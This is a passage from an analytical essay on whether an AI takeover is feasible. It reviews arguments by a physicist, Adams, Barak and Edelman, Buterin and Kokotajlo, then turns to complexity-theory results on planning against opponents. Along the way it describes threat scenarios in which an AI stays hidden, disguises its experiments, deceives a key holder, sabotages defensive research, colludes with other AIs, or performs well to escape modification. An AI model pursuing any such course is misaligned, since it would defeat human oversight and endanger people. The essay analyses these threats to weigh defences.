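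| 5. Deliver the weapon so that it strikes the whole world at once | Probably not |

The physicist calls these verdicts guesses, but puts the chance that at least one step fails the test above 99%.

That level of confidence doesn't require much confidence about any single step. Suppose that steps 1 and 3 are certain to pass and that the other three are independent. If each of those three has a 21% chance of passing, the chance that all three pass is 0.21³, or just under 1%. But the three may not be independent. A breakthrough in modelling molecules that made step 2 possible would probably help with step 4 too, and the chance that the whole plan passes would then be higher than 0.21³.

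The test is also stricter than a takeover requires. Steps 4 and 5 require the attack to kill almost everybody at nearly the same moment, but an AI could have a decisive advantage over people who were still alive. It also wouldn't have to invent a weapon from first principles if an existing one would do. *10 quick takes about AGI* objects to the physicist's statement that one incomputable step makes the whole plan incomputable, because an AI may find a way to avoid the step. The statement is true only if the planner has to follow a fixed list of steps and can't replace one when it gets stuck.

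The word "incomputable" adds to the confusion. In computer science, an uncomputable problem is one that no program can solve in every case, however long it runs. The physicist calls a step incomputable when it would take too much trial and error. That is a practical judgement about the state of science, and no theorem about computation establishes any of the five verdicts.

The physicist doesn't claim that the analysis shows world domination to be incomputable. A real AI would probably avoid this plan because it is so hard, and the physicist recommends studying more plausible plans in the same way. The physicist believes that no tractable plan can currently *guarantee* success at destroying humanity, but told readers that one with a 0.01% chance might exist. An adequate plan doesn't need a guarantee, so the dispute is over whether the best available plan's chance of success is closer to 0.01%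 or to the minimum the AI would accept.

### What experiments cost an attacker

An AI that can't calculate whether something will work can test it instead. The physicist replies that experiments would take time, lead to mistakes and risk exposing the AI. This objection applies to many plans besides Yudkowsky's, since any plan that depends on new technology may need experiments.

If calculation alone were enough, the AI might finish within days or weeks, before people could react. If a design failed and the AI had to run experiments to find out why, it might have to buy property, equip a laboratory, hire staff and invent a cover story for them. A molecular factory would speed up many of these experiments, but that doesn't help an AI still trying to build one.

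Even a perfect reasoner will sometimes be wrong if it has to work from incomplete information and rough models, and it can't correct every mistake afterwards. For example, an employee at the laboratory might notice the secrecy and report it, or a weapon might go off too early and warn people in time to respond.

The physicist considers discovery the most important of the three. While an AI stays hidden, it can collect resources and use people who don't know whom they are working for. If it openly declared war, people might bomb data centres and shut down the world's electricity supply, which humans can survive without but an AI can't. Someone could notice any of the AI's experiments, and weapon tests might attract attention by killing people. The physicist therefore suggests that defenders use other powerful AIs to watch for experiments by AIs.

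*10 quick takes about AGI* says that even a superintelligence might need some trial and error, but that its experiments would probably be quick or cheap. Machine learning already greatly reduces the number of experiments needed in drug research and materials science. People also designed engines and computer chips with far less trial and error than evolution would have needed. An AI would be limited to a single attempt only if people had already contained it, in which case the defenders would have done most of their work.

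How much this reply helps the AI depends on the kind of experiment. A program that looks for security holes can try thousands of inputs on its own copy of the software, where nobody else sees the failures. A physical process may take weeks however clever the experimenter is, and somebody has to supply the equipment. An AI already working in laboratories could hide its own tests among approved ones, which would make the physicist's proposed monitoring harder. If governments gave AIs control of weapons and factories, a takeover might need little new technology and so few experiments. The physicist's argument therefore applies most strongly to an AI that starts with few resources and has to invent new technology to gain power.

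### Barriers made of hard problems

In an April 2026 essay, Adams writes that anyone serious about putting obstacles around AI should build them out of computationally hard problems, as cryptographers do. Complexity theory classifies problems by every possible method of solving them, including methods no one has thought of yet, so it doesn't matter how clever the attacker is.

Adams expects AIs to be constrained even if people build no such barriers, because hard problems also occur naturally. He doesn't work out how to use cryptography for AI safety. He mainly wants to raise the standard of argument. He thinks people who call for extreme measures, such as nationalising the industry or banning whole branches of research, should have to support them with something at least as rigorous as complexity theory.

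Deliberate barriers are much easier to defend than natural ones. Cryptographers choose problems that seem hard in nearly every instance and draw an instance at random. They don't rely on NP-hardness, because it guarantees only that some instances of a problem are hard. One widely used code depends on the difficulty of factoring the product of two large primes. Decades of work have produced no fast way to do this on an ordinary computer, although nobody has shown that factoring is NP-hard and most researchers doubt that it is. A large enough quantum computer could do it quickly, so a barrier meant to last would have to use a different problem.

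Naturally occurring problems are not chosen to stop an attacker. Some political or engineering problems that an AI meets may be as hard as breaking a good code, while others of the same general type turn out to be easy. Hard problems also limit what people can do, as Adams notes, but they have not stopped people from building weapons or conquering one another.

People could deliberately create a barrier by equipping a data centre with chips that run only digitally signed programs and keeping the signing key on a device that is never connected to a network. An AI that wanted to run extra copies of itself there could not forge the signature, no matter how intelligent it was. But it might get around the barrier by deceiving the person who holds the key, finding a bug in the part of the chip that checks signatures, or renting computers somewhere else.

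Real break-ins mostly avoid the hard mathematical problem behind the encryption. Gwern lists many methods that the NSA has used or developed besides bugging computers and tapping cables. A USB drive can carry malicious software to a computer with no network connection. A spy agency can get a private key by legal order or burglary. It can deliberately weaken encryption software, and it can learn of accidental weaknesses long before the public does. Sometimes it can even attack the mathematical problem directly, because many systems use the same large numbers and one long calculation then opens all of them. Gwern concludes that the exact difficulty of factoring is often among the least important influences on a system's security.

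Adams's barriers are still useful, because they force an attacker to target a device, a key or a person. They are most useful when there are few ways around them and defenders watch every one. A government might achieve this for its missile launch codes, but hardly for every computer that an AI could rent.

*10 quick takes about AGI* takes the objection to an extreme. It accepts that a superintelligence may never break some codes, but asks why that would matter if the AI could take its victim and the victim's computer apart atom by atom. The example assumes, however, that the AI already has this technology. *10 quick takes* acknowledges that developing it might involve a hard problem of its own, but offers the success of human engineers as weak evidence that it wouldn't. That assessment seems about right, because people have solved many design problems that looked intractable, but we hear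 less about the designs that nobody could make work.

### Who has to show what

When sceptics show that one plan would fail, a common answer is that the AI would think of another. The physicist finds this answer unfair. Someone might claim that a newly started AI, locked in a box, could kill everyone on Earth within a minute by producing a burst of gamma rays. If a critic proves that this is impossible, the person can reply that the AI is much smarter than the critic and would figure something else out. No evidence could count against a claim defended this way. The physicist therefore holds that anyone who believes in a workable alternative has to show it.

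Computer security researchers don't call a system safe because one attack on it failed, since an attacker needs only one that works. Some encryption schemes have security proofs, but an attacker can still recover the key by measuring how long the computer takes to use it, because the proofs don't account for timing. Likewise, a proof that an AI can't take over within one model of the world may leave out the route it would use.

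The burden of proof depends on the claim. Anyone who says that an AI would almost certainly win has to give some reason to think that at least one adequate plan exists, beyond asserting that the AI would find one, and anyone who says that no AI could win has to give a reason that covers all plans, including those nobody has described. A blog post on the singularity from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, applies the first requirement to AI self-improvement. If machine design shows the diminishing returns seen in chess, intelligence might grow only slightly faster than linearly, so the post puts the burden of proof on those who predict an intelligence explosion. This is a fair answer to people who call the explosion certain, but it doesn't show that the explosion won't happen.

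Adams's demand for rigour is about a third question, what people should do while they don't know. The support a policy needs depends on how much would be lost if it were a mistake. A worldwide ban on AI research would sacrifice a great deal if the danger were imaginary, so it needs strong support. A modest chance that the danger is real would be enough to justify watching laboratories for unexplained experiments, which would sacrifice much less.

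The failure of Yudkowsky's plan is some evidence that other takeover plans would fail too, since, as the physicist points out, Yudkowsky had spent two decades on AI safety when he chose it. But he chose it to illustrate what a superintelligence might do, and he didn't claim it was the easiest route. Anyone who knows of an easier one has good reason not to publish it. Published plans are therefore a poor sample of the plans an AI could consider.

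Supporters also can't rescue the argument just by counting plans. If an AI had 100 plans, each with an independent 1% chance of being workable, the chance that at least one was workable would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If all 100 depended on the same doubtful technology, the chance would be nearer to 1%. Sceptics would have a much stronger case if they could find a hard step that every plan has to include. Staying hidden until the AI is too strong to stop, or surviving discovery, is a far better candidate than designing a molecular factory. An AI could skip the factory and try to win with ordinary weapons, stolen money and many copies of itself, but it can't use a different technology to replace staying hidden or surviving discovery.

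## The argument that adequate plans leave openings for defenders

Some sceptics accept that an adequate plan would be enough for an AI to gain a decisive advantage, but think the bar for adequacy is high. The AI would have to hide from the defenders or survive their response, and both become harder if the defenders improve. These sceptics argue that defenders get better tools as AI improves, and that a plan designed for today's defences may fail once those defences change. For example, the chance of success for the invented Plan A fell from 0.9 to 0.1 when the defenders went on alert.

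The second premise matters most for slow plans. Suppose a plan depends on five weaknesses, such as an unguarded server or a gullible official, and each has an independent 3% chance of disappearing each month. The chance that all five are still there after a month is 0.97⁵, or about 86%. After a year it is 0.97⁶⁰, or about 16%. An AI could look for new weaknesses as the old ones closed, so its real chances would be better, but it would have to keep revising its plan while the defenders kept changing.

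### People with AI tools against an AI

Barak and Edelman made a detailed version of this argument in 2022. They accept, for the sake of argument, that someone will build a powerful AI with long-term goals, but say a takeover would also require several important fields in which only AIs with long-term goals are powerful. Otherwise people could defend themselves with powerful AIs that had no such goals, and the hostile AI would have to beat people with that help rather than people as they are today.

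Long-term goals, in this argument, are goals that need planning on the scale of a takeover, which might involve founding many companies, winning elections in several countries and building secret laboratories. Designing a bridge or writing software counts as short-term. One reader objected that science also depends on long programmes. For example, the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem in geometry, before anyone knew whether it would work, and Grigori Perelman later turned the outline into a proof. This makes the distinction less clear, but defenders could still choose the long-term programme themselves and leave the shorter tasks to AI.

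Barak and Edelman expect short-term AIs to be powerful partly because they are easier to train. Suppose an AI receives a reward only after 1,000 steps, and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. Only about one in 23,000 attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) will reach the reward and teach it anything. An AI negotiating with a government also can't return to an earlier position and try again, as a chess program can. Developers therefore have good reason to train AIs on tasks that give quick feedback.

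An AI trained this way might have only short-term goals. Barak and Edelman give the example of GPT-3, a language model that learned by predicting the next word or part of a word. If a text repeats "blah" ten times, the next "blah" is easy to predict. A model whose goal was the best total score over a long passage might therefore write "blah" for ever. GPT-3 doesn't, because its training scored each prediction separately.

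They admit in a footnote, however, that training in short episodes might accidentally produce an AI with long-term goals. Such an AI could do well on every short task to keep its developers from changing it. The developers would then struggle to distinguish it from the tool they had meant to build.

### Why strategy might reward intelligence less

Barak and Edelman mainly argue that extra intelligence helps less with long-range strategy than with engineering. They compare strategy to weather forecasting, where a sophisticated model can be much more accurate than a simple one a few days ahead, but its advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer, until no model does better than a rule of thumb.

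Suppose that errors in a forecast double every three days, and that the forecast becomes useless once they have grown about a thousandfold. That takes ten doublings, or 30 days. A forecaster with data a thousand times more accurate would gain only another ten doublings, and so could predict 60 days ahead. If politics and war are like this, an AI would need far more accurate data to predict them even somewhat further ahead than people can.

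Barak and Edelman then imagine two ways a company might use AI. An AI adviser simulates the effects of possible decisions and recommends one, such as selling a product at a loss to win market share, with a reason people can check. An AI chief executive instead chooses a whole long-term strategy, which may have no short explanation, just as the only justification for sacrificing a queen in chess may be an enormous tree of moves and countermoves. The company would have to follow the strategy blindly and might see no benefit if it stopped halfway.

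They think AI advisers could plausibly be useful, but see little evidence that an AI chief executive would have much of an advantage. If they are right, people with AI advisers could plan almost as well as an AI acting alone, and could leave the engineering to other AIs.

However, Barak and Edelman's own footnote about chess gives reason for caution. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a program consistently beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human partner no longer adds anything. They would reply that chess is far more predictable than the world. But a defender who has to wait for human approval may still lose to an AI that doesn't.

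Another reader objected that an AI needs to find only one strategy that people can't match, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that none exists. They claim only that their conclusions are more likely true than false. A greater difficulty is that an AI might not need an elaborate strategy. Money, computers and allies will probably be useful whatever happens, even though nobody can predict next year's politics in detail. An AI could collect them and rely on its skill at engineering, where Barak and Edelman agree that intelligence helps a lot. Their argument then depends on the defenders' AIs being good enough at engineering to keep up.

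### The test scores of Swedish leaders

Barak and Edelman support their claim about strategy with data from Swedish army entrance tests, which Dal Bó and colleagues matched to men's later careers. The scores below are in standard deviations above the average, and earnings are in thousands of Swedish kronor a year.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | +0.4 | 675 |
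| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | +0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | +0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | +0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | +0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | +0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | +1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | +1.2 | 640 |

Doctors scored higher than the heads of large companies, who earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick processing of information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above average. Given how much companies pay their leaders, they think it unlikely that companies overlook cleverer candidates.

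The averages show that leaders aren't chosen mainly for their test scores, but intelligence could still help them a great deal. Suppose the heads of large companies are the 0.1% of people best suited to the job. Their suitability would average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. If suitability had a correlation of only 0.25 with test scores, their scores would average 0.25 × 3.4 = 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, as in the table. In this model, a higher score helps at every level, but other qualities matter more. The table also shows that larger companies have higher-scoring chief executives. Doctors may score well partly because medical schools select for academic ability.

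If the same relationship continued in a straight line beyond the human range, a candidate who was average in every other way would need a score about 12 standard deviations above the mean to reach the top 0.1% for suitability. No person has such a score. An AI might, but the data can't show whether the relationship would continue that far. People might also refuse to trust an AI as a leader, however well it planned.

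### How much of the intelligence is on each side

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Barak argues that the damage a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to others. He says North Korea might have ruled the world 200 years ago with its present weapons, but today it is poor and isolated. Barak thinks humanity would be doomed if only one superintelligence existed and it wanted to destroy us. If many existed, he thinks the outcome would depend on how many worked for the defenders.

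Barak suggests using computing power as a rough measure of intelligence and comparing how much attackers and defenders have. Intelligence might help attackers more, however. If defenders have 20 times as much computing power but each unit is five times as useful to attackers, the defenders' advantage falls from 20-fold to fourfold. Whether that is enough depends on how much harder it is to protect the world than to attack it. Barak expects very large attacks to be disproportionately difficult, since killing a thousand people in one attack is much harder than killing the same number in many small ones.

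In 2022, Barak described the defenders as people using AIs with only short-term goals. In 2025, he argued instead that humanity can survive as long as superintelligent AIs that follow their instructions outweigh those that don't. To meet that condition, developers would have to solve much of the problem of making AIs obey. Barak says nobody yet knows how to do this as reliably as high-stakes uses would require. He also warns that institutions adapt slowly. Commercial aviation took 50 years to cut its death rate per kilometre about a hundredfold, and he doesn't think AI developers have 50 years.

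### Defenders who stand still

*My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) applies the argument to AI 2027, a takeover scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, an AI called Consensus-1 kills most people with biological weapons in mid-2030 and sends drones after the survivors. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay much the same. Yet the same scenario has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install air filters and sensors in buildings.

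Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne diseases fourfold, rapid warnings to infected people threefold, and stronger immune defences in the airways 1.5-fold. Together these would cut it 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5). One person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so an 18-fold cut would reduce that number to one or fewer, and outbreaks would die out. But his overall estimate ranges from 10- to 20-fold, and a 10-fold cut would leave measles spreading.

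Incomplete coverage would weaken the protection considerably. Suppose each measure covers half the occasions on which the disease could spread, independently of the others. Clean air would then reduce transmission to 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625 of its former level, only a 1.6-fold cut. The other two measures would give 1.5-fold and 1.2-fold cuts, and together the three would cut transmission about 2.9-fold. Someone who would have infected 18 others without these measures would still infect about six.

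Buterin concedes that many of his defences are unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world. He also acknowledges that they don't cover every weapon in the scenario, such as mosquito-sized drones, and that a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous even if people survived. But he thinks defenders could achieve something useful without winning outright, because an AI that already had a powerful position might not risk an attack that would probably fail in part.

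The chance of success an AI would require before attacking depends on what it has to lose. If a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI, a failed attempt 0, and its current position 0.8, it would attack only if its chance of success were above 0.8. Defences that reduced the chance to 0.7 would therefore deter it. But an AI that expected its owners to replace it next month might value its current position at only 0.1, and the same defences would not deter it.

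Buterin says a large-scale defence can work only if local authorities that the AI doesn't control run physical security, the AI can't disable all their defences at once by hacking, and it hasn't persuaded nearly everyone that defence is unnecessary. To help people resist persuasion, he proposes that they use AIs on their own devices to check what they read and hear. If time is short, he would start with politicians, civil servants and others who make the important decisions.

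When Buterin wrote, the length of tasks AIs could finish without help had been doubling about every seven months. The ability to finish longer tasks could benefit either side, but it weakens Barak and Edelman's 2022 assumption that AI's advantage will remain in short ones.

### Replies from the scenario's side

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, grants that a rival company with a trustworthy superintelligence could prepare in time against any particular strategy, including biological weapons. He also says that a real takeover would probably be messier than the one in the AI 2027 scenario. But he expects no such rival to exist. In the scenario's takeover ending, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. He also imagines the leading companies absorbing or crushing the others before the attack, so that nearly all the new technology comes from AIs that want to take over.

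Kokotajlo also thinks a six-month lead might be too much for the defenders to overcome, and would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader. Tom Davidson replied in the same discussion that six months seems manageable, because building physical infrastructure, and so taking over, would take years. They could both be right about different parts of the contest. If preparing an attack or a defence takes three years, defenders who are six months behind will have finished five-sixths of their work when the attacker is ready. In software, six months could matter much more. A six-month lead would make the leader 64 times as capable if AI ability doubled every month, but only twice as capable if it doubled every six months.

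Buterin made a similar point in an interview with 80,000 Hours, saying that the ratio between AIs stays constant if they all grow exponentially at the same rate, but the leader pulls away if the growth rate rises. He considers a sudden breakthrough the worst case, because whoever made it could use it to find further improvements before anyone else.

Abram Demski raised another objection in the discussion of Buterin's essay. If all the best AIs have joined the attack, they could refuse to develop the crucial defences or produce poor versions of them. Even thousands of AI companies might not provide independent defenders, because they would train their AIs with similar methods and data.

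Davidson suggested that employees could catch such sabotage by asking an AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects while human experts drew up their own list. If the AI missed a great idea that the experts found, the employees would have reason to suspect it and could train it to stop holding back. Kokotajlo doubted that this would work on an AI its owners trusted. Such an AI could fund many impressive defensive projects and neglect only those that would stop a takeover, and people would disagree about whether the omissions were sinister. Davidson himself thought a company was unlikely to put so much effort into checking.

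Hostile AIs might not help one another. Davidson argued that a single AI could betray the others to people for a reward, and that people could use the law to make their promises credible. Lukas Finnveden thought that people probably wouldn't offer enough, and that very capable AIs might arrange to share power after a takeover. Thane Ruthenis went further and said that people could never enforce a deal with a superintelligence. But if the AIs' aims conflict, an adequate plan has to withstand betrayal by other AIs as well as human resistance.

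A takeover might also begin after the defenders have handed over much of their power. Kokotajlo pointed out that it wouldn't be enough for France to protect its electricity grid from hacking if it then had to fight robot armies built in the United States and China. Buterin's first condition, local control of security, is meant to prevent this. Finnveden suggested using AIs from different companies in different military units, though he worried that they might still conspire. Kokotajlo agreed that a country could do this, but expected competition with China and trust in the leading AI to prevent it.

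### Finding flaws and fixing them

Software security tests whether better AI favours defenders, because the same tool can find a flaw for someone who wants to fix it or exploit it. Buterin expects attackers to benefit at first if only they have an excellent tool. He expects that once everyone has one, developers can run it before releasing a program, and attackers will find nothing left to exploit. He does expect some flaws to remain in unimportant programs and where it is hard to work out what people want, but not in systems that keep people alive.

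His evidence for the trend is weak. He extrapolates a falling rate of bugs per thousand lines of code from a survey he had an AI research tool produce, and the survey assumes the use of the best security techniques. He says his view is more optimistic than many experts'. His other argument is harder to dismiss. AI 2027 imagines 100 million superintelligent copies running at 2,400 times human speed. If they couldn't write secure code, he says, superintelligence would be much less powerful than the scenario assumes.

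Barak and Edelman similarly hope that AI will help people build more formally verified systems, which are programs mathematically proven to do what their specifications require. Such a proof doesn't rule out a mistake in the specification or a flaw in the hardware, so Buterin also wants chips whose construction people can verify.

Programs already in use stay vulnerable until somebody installs each repair. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* gives the example of MD5, which produces a short fingerprint of a file to show whether anyone has altered it. Researchers knew of weaknesses in 1996, and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used MD5 in 2020. Better tools for finding flaws would have done little to speed up its replacement after 2004.

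AI could even help both sides and leave defenders worse off. Suppose that, after a flaw becomes public, developers need two days to write a repair and users need another 30 to install it, while attackers need ten days to write an attack. Users are exposed for 22 days. If AI cuts both writing times to an hour but installation still takes 30 days, users are exposed for 30 days. To judge whether AI has helped defenders, researchers would have to measure when users install repairs and when attacks begin, not just count the flaws AI finds or the repairs it writes.

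### Who moves first

Defenders have to be ready all the time because an attacker may be able to choose its moment. If defenders were on alert 95% of the time, an attacker that struck at random would usually meet an alerted defence. One that could tell when they had relaxed would wait until then, and Plan A would have its full 0.9 chance of success. Waiting is also risky, because someone might discover the AI, a rival might act first, or better defences might arrive. Buterin and Kokotajlo agree that if superhuman AI took longer to arrive, people would have more time to develop and install defences.

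Defenders might not use the openings that an adequate plan leaves. In the discussion of Buterin's essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to the general idea of defensive AI by asking why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of psychosis brought on by chatbots before the problem appeared. He added that Covid-19 hadn't led governments to stop risky research on viruses or invest heavily in early defences. Barak draws a more hopeful lesson from the pandemic, because governments mobilised quickly and imposed harsh restrictions. Both can be right, since governments can respond quickly to an emergency they recognise and still prepare badly for the next one. That record favours the defenders if they are likely to survive the first attack, but otherwise it favours the attacker.

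### What the defenders would need

For the sceptics to be right, some defenders must have AIs that the attacker doesn't control and that aren't too far behind the attacker's own. These AIs must be reliable, and people must be able to check that they aren't secretly helping the attacker. The defenders must have their most important protections in place before an attack, and enough physical force under independent control to keep fighting if some of those protections fail. They must also notice the attack early enough, or survive its opening for long enough, to change their response.

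To deter an AI, defenders need only make failure likely enough that it prefers to keep what it has. This works only if the AI knows how likely failure is and has something worth keeping.

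## What complexity theory proves about good-enough plans against an opponent

Complexity theorists have proved a good deal about planning against an opponent. How much of it applies to an AI that wants only an adequate plan depends on what the AI needs to know:

1. Is there a plan that beats every possible defence?
2. Is there a plan that beats the particular defence it faces?
3. Is there a plan that beats a defender who makes mistakes, with probability at least *p*?

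Even in rock-paper-scissors, whether a plan is adequate depends on the opponent and on *p*, the required probability of winning. No choice beats every defence, but paper beats a player who always chooses rock. Against someone who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, paper wins with probability 0.5, which is adequate if *p* is 0.5 but not if *p* is 0.6.

In a contest with only winning and losing, a plan that beats every defence is already optimal. An AI that insists on such a plan therefore saves no work by looking for a "good enough" plan instead of the best one. Settling for an adequate plan can save work only against a particular defence or a fallible defender. The best-known hardness results for games are about beating every defence, so they don't by themselves refute the claim that an AI needs only an adequate plan.

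### Beating every defence

A standard model of a contest is a logical formula whose variables two players set in turn. The planner wants the formula to come out true and the opponent wants it false. If the formula is "*x* equals *y*", with the opponent setting *x* and the planner setting *y*, whoever moves second can win, the planner by copying the opponent's choice or the opponent by choosing the other value. Logicians call this a quantified Boolean formula, and deciding which player can force a win in an arbitrary one is PSPACE-complete.

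PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. Contests of limited length are in PSPACE because a computer can follow one line of play to the end, note who won, and reuse the same memory for the next line. But it may have to follow a great many lines. Ten turns with 20 options each give 20¹⁰ lines, or about 10¹³. A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything else in the class. PSPACE includes all of NP, so a fast method for these formulas would also give a fast way to find the travelling salesman's shortest tour. As with NP-hard problems, nobody has proved that no such method exists.

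EXPTIME is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time at most 2 raised to some polynomial in the problem's size. It is proven that no polynomial-time method exists for an EXPTIME-complete problem, even if P = NP. *Computing a Perfect Strategy for n×n Chess Requires Time Exponential in N* (Fraenkel and Lichtenstein, 1981) proves that a generalised form of chess is EXPTIME-complete. This version lets the board grow to any size and drops the rule that allows a player to claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so games can last exponentially long. If a rule limits the number of moves to a polynomial in the size of the board, the problem is in PSPACE. This gives some support to the sceptics' view that long contests are especially hard to plan.

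Lichtenstein and Sipser (1980) showed that Go is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE. In 1983, J. M. Robson showed that it is EXPTIME-complete when the only repetition the rules forbid is immediately restoring the previous position. *Complexity of Large Variants*, a page on a website about chess variants, puts checkers in the same class as chess and Othello one level below, as PSPACE-complete.

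These results describe how difficulty grows as the board gets bigger, so they don't cover the fixed-size boards that people actually play on. Ordinary chess has a finite number of positions, so in principle a table could list the best move in each one. The table would be far too large to build, but that follows from the number of positions in chess rather than from these results.

A huge number of possible moves doesn't make a game hard either. Fraenkel points out that nim, at a moderate size, has more possible moves than chess but a very easy winning strategy. In nim, two players take turns to remove any number of objects from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last object wins. To find a winning move:

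1. Write the size of each pile in binary. Piles of 3, 4 and 5 become 011, 100 and 101.
2. Count the 1s in each column. Here the counts are 2, 1 and 2.
3. Make a move that leaves every count even. Taking two objects from the pile of 3 leaves 001, 100 and 101, with counts of 2, 0 and 2.

Any move the opponent makes next will leave at least one count odd, and the player can always make them all even again. By doing this each turn, the player beats every defence without examining any of them.

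A game's length alone doesn't make it hard to plan, either. Fraenkel distinguishes the time needed to compute a strategy from the time needed to play the game, and allows a good strategy to take exponential time to play out. In one of his examples, players take turns subtracting a small number from a score. Suppose the score starts at a billion, each player may subtract from 1 to 9, and whoever reaches zero wins. The second player can win by making each pair of moves add up to ten, for example by answering 3 with 7. This strategy is simple enough for a child to work out, even though the game lasts 200 million moves.

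A sceptic therefore can't show that takeover is intractable by multiplying the options at each step or pointing out that there are many steps. The difficulty has to come from the lack of a shortcut like the ones in these games. For generalised chess, the theorem rules out any shortcut that works quickly in all positions.

### When good enough is hard too

The travelling salesman problem with arbitrary distances shows that Gwern's point that an AI can settle for approximate answers has limits. For some problems, researchers have found exactly how close to optimal an answer can be before it becomes hard to guarantee.

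The clearest example is Max-3SAT, a puzzle with no opponent. The planner sets each variable in a list to true or false, trying to satisfy as many conditions, called clauses, as possible. In the version used here, each clause names three different variables and a value for each, such as "*a* is true, or *b* is false, or *c* is true", and is satisfied if at least one variable has its named value. Only one of the eight ways to set the three variables fails, so a random setting satisfies the clause with probability 7/8. With 800 clauses, random settings satisfy 700 on average.

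A planner can guarantee at least that average. It sets the variables one at a time. Before setting each one, it calculates how many clauses it would expect to satisfy if the variable were true and if it were false, with all the remaining variables set at random. The current expectation is the average of these two numbers, so at least one of them is no lower. The planner always chooses the value with the higher expectation, so the expectation starts at 700 and never falls. Once every variable is set, the expectation equals the actual number of satisfied clauses, which must therefore be at least 700.

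Håstad proved in *Some Optimal Inapproximability Results* that this simple method gives essentially the best guarantee of any fast method, unless P = NP. Guaranteeing any fixed fraction above 7/8 is NP-hard, even if the planner knows that some setting satisfies every clause, as *Approximating Satisfiable Satisfiability Problems* also notes. The best earlier result had ruled out only guarantees above 77/80, or 770 clauses in 800.

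Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to tell formulas in which some setting satisfies every clause from formulas in which no setting satisfies more than 88.5% of the clauses, or 708 in 800. A fast method that always satisfied 710 clauses in 800 (88.75%) when it was possible to satisfy them all would tell the two kinds apart, because it could reach 710 only with the first kind. Guaranteeing 710 is therefore as hard as finding an exact solution, even though 700 is easy to reach. A satisficer whose bar is 690 has an easy job, but no fast method will always get it to a bar of 710.

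The 800 clauses only illustrate the proportions, since the theorem concerns formulas of unlimited size. A particular formula with 800 clauses may be quite easy to solve. Rintanen's program solved an airport planning problem with far more clauses.

Håstad's results for linear equations are closer to a problem a real planner might face. Each equation requires the sum of three variables, each 0 or 1, to be even or odd. A random setting of the variables satisfies about half the equations. If some setting satisfies them all, a computer can find it quickly with Gaussian elimination, but this method is very sensitive to incorrect equations. If errors in 1% of the equations mean that the best setting satisfies only 99% of them, no fast method can guarantee a setting that satisfies even 51%, barely more than random guessing achieves, unless P = NP. If some part of a takeover plan had this structure,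 an AI with nearly perfect information could be far worse off than one with perfect information. Many other calculations tolerate small errors well, so this result doesn't apply to all planning with imperfect data.

### Estimates against a perfect opponent

Adding an opponent can make even a rough estimate harder to compute. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, studied a version of the clause puzzle in which the planner and an opponent take turns setting the variables. The goal is to calculate how many clauses the planner can guarantee to satisfy, whatever the opponent does. They proved that, for some fixed level of accuracy, estimating this number is PSPACE-hard, which makes it as hard as computing the number exactly.

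The proof starts with a debate in which two sides take turns writing arguments, one that a mathematical claim is true and the other that it is false. A judge reads only a few characters of the debate, chosen at random. Condon and colleagues showed that, for every problem in PSPACE, the debate can be formatted so that these characters let the judge identify the winner with high probability.

They then turned each sample that the judge might read into a small group of clauses, all of which hold exactly when that sample would favour the side arguing for the claim. That side is the planner. If the claim is true, the planner can satisfy every clause. If it is false, the opponent can make at least one clause fail in at least half of the groups. If each group has ten clauses, for example, the planner can then satisfy at most 95% of the total. Anyone who could reliably tell whether the planner can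 satisfy 100% of the clauses or at most 95% could therefore decide whether the claim was true, and so could solve any problem in PSPACE.

Translating a problem into a debate makes it longer. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* later gave a much shorter construction, in which the length of the new debate only slightly exceeds the size of the circuits that define the ordinary one. This matters when applying such a theorem outside mathematics, because if the translation greatly enlarges the problem, the theorem shows only that enormous contests are hard.

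Coarser guarantees can still be easy to find. Condon and colleagues considered the case in which every clause contains at least one variable that the planner controls. The planner can cross out the opponent's variables and use a fast method to set its own so that at least half of the shortened clauses are satisfied. Those clauses then hold whatever the opponent chooses, so with 800 clauses the planner is sure of at least 400. Estimating the most it could guarantee to within a sufficiently small margin is still PSPACE-hard. An adequate plan is therefore easy to find if 400 clauses are enough, but may be infeasible to find if the planner needs a result close to the optimum.

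For another game, even a rough estimate of how long a player can hold out is hard to compute. In a children's word game, two players take turns naming countries, each beginning with the last letter of the one before, until somebody is stuck. In the mathematical generalisation, the players take turns moving a marker along the arrows of a diagram, using each arrow only once. Condon and colleagues studied how many moves a player can keep this game going, even if that player eventually loses. They proved that it is PSPACE-hard to estimate this number to within a factor that grows with the size of the diagram. Allowing a fixed margin of error, even a factor of a thousand, therefore doesn't make the problem easy in general.

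Survival time is closer to what an AI in hiding would care about than a count of clauses is. But the players of the word game can see the whole diagram, whereas an AI and the people defending against it would each be unsure what the other could do. Nobody can apply the theorem to that contest without showing that it has the same structure as the game.

### Defences that the planner knows

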